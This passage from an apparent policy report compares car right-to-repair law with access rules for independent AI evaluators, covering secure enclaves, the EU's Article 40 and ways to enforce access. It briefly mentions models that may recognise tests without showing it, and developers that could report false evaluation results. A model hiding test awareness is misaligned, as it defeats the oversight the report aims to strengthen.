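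Trask and colleagues call Flash-Lite "frontier-class", which is generous. It was the fastest and cheapest model in its family, had been on general sale for a year, and ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least

1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5,

or 13 such chips, before counting the memory it needs while running. The enclave would then have to cover many connected machines, which Trask and colleagues name as their next goal.

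### Why people cost more than computing

Encryption in the enclave adds less than 5% to the computing work, according to Nvidia's 2023 measurements of the chip, which Trask and colleagues cite. That figure may not hold for a large model spread over many machines. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that such methods needed to become much more efficient before they could work for frontier models.

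For now, the larger burden is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. Lawyers have to agree who may see which results, and engineers on each side have to check that the other's code is safe. Faster chips do not shorten either task, and some of the work may have to be repeated for a new evaluator or after a change in the model's software. Trask and colleagues hope that standard checks will eventually make the process as simple as looking for the padlock in a web browser.

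An earlier trial had shown that the computing was manageable. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used PySyft to test GPT-2, an old model whose weights anyone can download, on five rows of a public biology dataset. The secure part took just over a minute. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that this trial protected nothing confidential. The 2026 test did protect confidential material, so Google's engineers, security staff and legal staff all had to accept the method. That makes it the more important result, even though the model was still small.

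### Simpler safeguards and their cost in independence

A developer can avoid most of this work by having evaluators work in a supervised room or on the developer's own computers. Apollo Research suggests using the developer's computers to read raw chains of thought in bulk, with a limit on how much data can leave. In either setup, evaluators can explore freely and follow up on surprises, which is harder in an enclave where both sides must approve each new piece of code. But the developer can see what interests the evaluators and controls the speed of their work, as OpenAI did when it set METR's token limits.

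The developer can also run the test itself, as Apollo has proposed for checkpoints. EleutherAI's *third party evals* describes a version for training data, in which the evaluator writes code and tries it on imitation data before the code runs on the real data. No secret material has to leave the company. But a developer that runs the test on its own can see the questions and report false answers, and experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that an evaluator who sees only the final answers could not detect the falsehoods.

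Contracts can cover what evaluators remember after they leave, which technical controls cannot. Hurel and colleagues include non-compete clauses among their safeguards, and Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed limits on working for rivals. Such limits protect training methods but make evaluators more dependent on one company. A narrower promise not to disclose or use particular secrets would leave evaluators more independent, though breaches would be harder for the developer to detect.

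### Which security objections remain

A working enclave largely resolves the concern that a test would expose the model's weights. If the model fits in an enclave and the evaluator needs only its answers, the developer can no longer justify refusing a test for that reason alone. An enclave also resolves evaluators' concern that developers will train on their questions, provided that someone other than the developer can verify it.

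Enclaves have not yet enabled the deeper tests that Apollo Research wants. AVERI had black-box access, meaning that it received answers to its questions. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has designed a way to run grey-box tests in an enclave, according to its technical partner Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave services. An enclave could also suit tests that alter a model, because the evaluator would change a temporary copy and could not tamper with the one customers use.

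An enclave also cannot settle disputes over trade secrets that are themselves evidence of risk. Developers and evaluators still have to agree by contract on what the evaluator may publish.

Double-blind testing also makes misuse by an evaluator harder to notice. If an evaluator asks a version without safeguards how to make a weapon, the developer sees neither the question nor the answer. The developer cannot review suspicious questions without breaking the evaluator's secrecy, so it has to rely more on vetting evaluators beforehand, as carmakers do with repairers who handle key codes.

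## Which lessons carry over to AI evaluators

AI lawmakers could copy six provisions from car repair law: vetting, a parity rule, a standard interface, limits on fees, deadlines for disputes and a regulator that can impose fines. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act offers a check on how well these would work for software. It gives independent researchers a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month.

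| | Who holds the right | What the firm must share | Price | Security conditions | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US emissions law | Anyone who repairs vehicles | Listed emissions data and tools, and at least what dealers get | "Fair and reasonable", reviewed by EPA | Few, mainly for anti-theft codes | EPA, with daily fines |
| 2014 repair agreement | Nobody in law, though carmakers promise access to owners and repairers | What dealers get, with little wireless data | "Fair and reasonable" | Vetting for key codes | A panel that cannot compel |
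| Massachusetts 2020 | The car's owner | All mechanical data, and commands needed for repairs | No separate rule for the platform | A login system that carmakers may not run | The state, after long litigation |
| EU vehicle rules | Repairers, toolmakers, parts dealers, publishers | Listed data and tools | "Reasonable and proportionate" | A closed list of checks | Approval authorities and courts |
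| Australia | Every repairer | What any other repairer or dealer gets, without telematics | Fair market value | Police checks or training for some information | A competition regulator, through the courts |
| Article 40 | Independent researchers | Data for studying risks to society | Free for public data | A regulator sets them for internal data | The Commission, with fines of up to 6% of turnover |
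| AI agreements in 2026 | Nobody | What the contract allows | Varies, often free credits | The developer sets them | Nobody outside the contract |

The AI agreements most resemble the 2014 repair agreement, but they lack even a dispute panel like the one it created. Apollo Research has proposed a parity rule for AI, and Brundage and colleagues have proposed an accreditation scheme for auditors. The other AI rules suggested here are untested inferences from the record, as are the judgements of how strongly the car cases support each rule.

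### Article 40 and the fine against X

Researchers have been able to demand public platform data, such as posts, since 2023. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing this access. A US House committee later released the decision, which Marsh and Seiling (2026) analyse in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*.

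For the first five months, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024, it approved 4.7% of applications. Three employees handled the work part-time, and X often asked an applicant for more detail on one point, then rejected the application on another. Anyone could buy equivalent access for $5,000 a month or more. The Commission decided that eligible researchers must get the data free and that X may not use contracts to stop them from collecting it automatically.

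X has challenged the decision in court, arguing that the Commission read the article too broadly, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-120/26* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the company six months from July 2026 to carry out the plan, so X has until January 2027 to provide access that the law has required since 2023. The board that advises the Commission had called the plan insufficient.

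A separate procedure, open since October 2025, covers internal data and is closer to what AI evaluators need. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), a national regulator vets the researchers and decides how they get the data. The regulator can require a secure computing environment, whose operator must provide enough computing power for the research. Researchers must promise to make their results free to the public.

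The company has 15 days to object, and the text of the Act in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* allows only two grounds: the company does not have the data, or access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. When it objects, it must also propose an alternative. Commercial concerns can change how it provides access but do not automatically justify a refusal.

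These are better terms than most AI evaluators have, but they have given researchers almost no access. Researchers had filed nearly 50 requests by May 2026 without obtaining any data, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports from a conference that regulators had still approved none by mid-September. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) contradicts this, saying that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using such access, but even if so, very few researchers had it.

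The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied to study TikTok on the day the portal opened and waited about 80 working days for an answer. The application failed five of the regulator's seven criteria, so TikTok never had to refuse access. Two team members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, but the regulator still wanted more evidence of the team's independence and data security, among other things.

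Article 40 will soon apply to an AI developer. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has four months to comply (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The designation is based on ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it unsettled how far the duties extend to ordinary chat. Article 40 concerns services already in use, so it is unlikely to help anyone test an unreleased model.

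### Parity with whom?

The car cases strongly support a parity rule, which gives outsiders the same access as insiders, as a minimum. Under EPA's rule, parity stopped carmakers from claiming that information they gave hundreds of dealers was secret. But parity doesn't help outsiders get information that insiders also lack, and dealers don't have most carmakers' wireless data.

AI developers have no dealers whose access could set the standard for independent evaluators. It would be better to compare evaluators' access with that of everyone who works on the model, including the researchers who train it, than with that of the developer's safety staff alone. Otherwise, a developer could restrict its safety team's access and owe outsiders no more. The original REPAIR Act similarly compared independents with the carmaker as well as its dealers.

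Even this would not have helped METR at OpenAI, where the staff had also lost access to the main model. An AI law could therefore follow the EPA and add a list of required access to the parity rule. It could entitle qualified evaluators to any kind of access that the developer's staff or contractors have used to study the model, and in every case to raw chains of thought, fine-tuning and activations. It would not allow evaluators to copy the model's weights.

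### Interfaces and fees

The diagnostic port supports the case for a standard interface. Congress chose a simple function, reading fault codes, and new cars had the port within six years. The 2020 Massachusetts law shows why an interface shouldn't be mandated too early. It required a platform that nobody had built and gave carmakers only months to build it.

An AI law could start by requiring a common format for answers, log-probabilities and fine-tuning, which some developers' APIs already offer. It could add activations once a standards body had tested a format for them on several models. Evaluators could then reuse their software instead of rewriting it for each developer. However, a standard format would not stop a developer from supplying false data, just as the standard diagnostic port did not stop Volkswagen from cheating on emissions tests.

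Support for limiting fees is weaker. EPA dropped its price caps, Australia's regulator finds fair market value hard to enforce, and none of the car laws has a formula for setting fees. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large technology companies, offers a more exact method. It requires Google to share search data with rival search engines. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* explains that the Commission bases the price on incremental cost, the extra cost of supplying the data, though in the article's view this leaves questions open.

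For AI, the law could make access free, as the Commission did for X's public data, and require developers to charge evaluators only the incremental cost of computing. If that cost were a quarter of what customers pay, the $400,000 of credits that METR used at OpenAI would cost an evaluator $100,000. Small evaluators would still need a free allowance, but if the law set it, they would depend less on a developer's generosity.

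### Vetting by someone other than the developer

NASTF and SERMI provide strong evidence that an outside body can vet people for many firms. Both check a person once, then let them deal with every participating carmaker. Article 40, by contrast, makes researchers qualify again for each project. Maine's platform stalled because the state had not set up the body to run it. An AI law should therefore make each evaluator's approval last several years, and it should take effect only once an approving body exists or a government institute can stand in for it.

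Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Under an access law, anyone with the right certificate could ask any developer for access. A developer that suspected misuse could suspend the evaluator at once, but would have to send its evidence to the approving body, as European carmakers must send theirs to an approval authority.

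Car law is less useful for judging competence. Scherer notes that US federal law requires certification only for mechanics who service air conditioners, though some states go further. Bad evaluations may be harder to notice than bad repairs, because a badly repaired car usually still does not work, while a bad evaluator's report may be reassuring.

### Deadlines, fines and the power to delay

There is little evidence that deadlines work on their own. Repairers seldom use the 2014 agreement's procedure or Australia's mediation, although both have short time limits. The EU's ten-day review of suspensions is a better model because the authority can order the carmaker to restore access, but the review has been in force only since June 2026. A similar rule for AI evaluators could give an independent arbiter ten days to issue a binding decision.

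The record on fines is also poor. Regulators in the United States and Australia have seldom penalised carmakers over repair information. The fine against X was substantial but came about two years after the duty began.

A daily fine also has to exceed what the firm gains by refusing. If a new model earns $10 million a day, a developer fined $1 million a day pays no more for ten days of refusal than it would lose from one day of delay. Postponing the release avoids this problem because the developer loses more when the model is worth more. Volkswagen admitted its fraud only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels.

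The Volkswagen case is only one case, and it concerned fraud, not repair data. European authorities do not seem to have used their similar power over repair information. Still, the case is good enough evidence to prefer a power to delay over fines alone. An AI regulator could postpone a release while the developer defied the arbiter, and use daily fines for models already on sale, which it would be too late to postpone.

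### Objections to the comparison

A repairer acts for the car's owner. Maine's Automotive Right to Repair Working Group explains that the state's law gives a shop access to the platform only with the owner's authorisation and for a limited time. An AI evaluator has no such client, so arguments from public harm carry over but arguments from ownership do not. Congress opened the diagnostic port to reduce air pollution, and Article 40 gives rights to researchers who act for no particular user. But a car's owner also chooses the mechanic, and without an owner, a law has to settle which evaluators may examine which model.

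That choice matters because an evaluator's findings can prevent a developer's launch, whereas a successful repair takes at most one job away from a carmaker's dealers. The analogy with vehicle repair fails here. Repair laws have no rules on publication because mechanics don't have findings to publish, and the laws don't need to stop carmakers from choosing lenient mechanics.

Lawmakers writing rules for AI would have to find these provisions outside repair law. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act makes publication a condition of access, and the EU's AI code normally lets a developer delay publication by no more than 30 working days. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. A regulator could go further and assign accredited evaluators by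 rotation.

The danger of leaks is also greater in AI. A stolen key code endangers one car, but a thief can copy stolen weights without limit, and revoking an evaluator's certificate would not bring them back. Suppose that each evaluator who holds a copy has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year. For *n* independent evaluators, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

or about 1% for ten evaluators and 63% for 1,000. This is a decisive argument against distributing weights as widely as repair manuals. It is a much weaker one against letting evaluators query a model or study its activations on hardware they do not control, since they would never hold a copy.

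Independent repair shops are plentiful, while only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model in depth. A universal right of access would therefore be of little immediate use, though it could attract people to the field. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small organisations pool their expertise. Goyal and colleagues describe a spectrum that runs from a few embedded evaluators with deep access to many outsiders with more independence and less access. Scherer notes that Massachusetts law treats a car dealer as an independent repairer of makes it is not franchised to sell. The equivalent in AI would be a rival developer's safety team, which has the skills but is also the evaluator a developer would least trust with its secrets.

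Relying on complaints is also unwise because there are so few evaluators. American repair shops file one complaint a year for every 1,900 shops. At that rate, a group of 20 evaluators would file one every 95 years. Evaluators might complain more often because each refusal matters more to them, but they also need the developer's goodwill, which might discourage them. A regulator should require regular reports of refused requests, as the Deere settlement does for complaints about repair access.

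Carmakers generally settle a design years before they sell it, whereas AI developers may change a model, its safeguards or its instructions at any time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. These frequent changes are a good reason to avoid long lists of required data, which soon go out of date. They also strengthen the case for a parity rule, under which outsiders' access changes with the developer's own tools. The car industry's deadlines are far too long for systems that change this often.

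### A refused request three weeks before release

In a hypothetical case, an approved evaluator asks for a model's activations 21 days before its release, to check whether the model recognises tests without indicating this in its output. The developer refuses, citing trade secrets. The time limits in this example come from real laws and agreements.

Repair rules mainly apply to cars already on sale, and even the EU doesn't require manufacturers to provide repair information until the day a car reaches the market. If lawmakers applied these rules to AI unchanged, the evaluator would get nothing before a model's release. The example therefore assumes that lawmakers have extended the rules to unreleased models.

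Under rules modelled on the 2014 agreement, an evaluator who complained in writing on the day of the refusal would have to give the developer 30 days to solve the problem. The developer could therefore release the model on day 21 and answer on day 30. If the evaluator then appealed at once, a panel would decide by day 60, almost six weeks after the release. The panel would rule for the evaluator only if the insiders named in the parity rule had used activations, and the developer could ignore that ruling.

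In theory, a rule modelled on the 2020 Massachusetts law would let an evaluator log in to a standard platform and read a model's activations without the developer's permission. But if no independent body ran the login system, the developer could sue, arguing that the law forced it to open the model to anyone, and the state might agree to delay enforcement, as Massachusetts did at first. The carmakers' lawsuit has now lasted six years. The developer could also remove the function that exports activations, as Kia and Subaru did when they switched off telematics.

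European rules would give the evaluator a better start. The developer could impose only the checks on a closed list, such as an approved tool and a record of its use, and could not restrict access on a general claim of trade secrecy. If the developer suspended the evaluator for suspected misuse, an authority would have to review the decision within ten days, which would leave 11 days for the test. An outright refusal would break the rules, but the ten-day limit covers only suspensions, so the evaluator would have to rely on the authority threatening to withhold approval.

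Even 11 days would be too few. Charnock and colleagues recommend more than 20 working days, or about 28 calendar days, for tests that include activations. If a dispute takes *d* days and the test takes *t*, the evaluator has to make the request at least *d* + *t* days before release:

- with a ten-day review, 10 + 28 = 38 days
- with the 2014 procedure, 60 + 28 = 88 days
- with Article 40's limit of 80 working days for a first decision, 112 + 28 = 140 days

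A request made 21 days before release is too late under all three. Lawmakers could require developers to offer access at least 38 days before release, but release dates move and developers keep changing their models until launch. Pausing the release during a dispute would be more reliable. Developers would reasonably object that an evaluator could delay a launch with repeated late requests, so the arbiter should be able to reject requests that the evaluator could have made earlier.

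Article 40's duty to propose an alternative could also preserve part of the test. The developer might offer a single layer's activations, processed on protected hardware, which could be enough for a test like the lie detection that Goyal and colleagues studied. Accepting log-probabilities and more transcripts instead would be riskier, because that substitute did not work for every model they tested.
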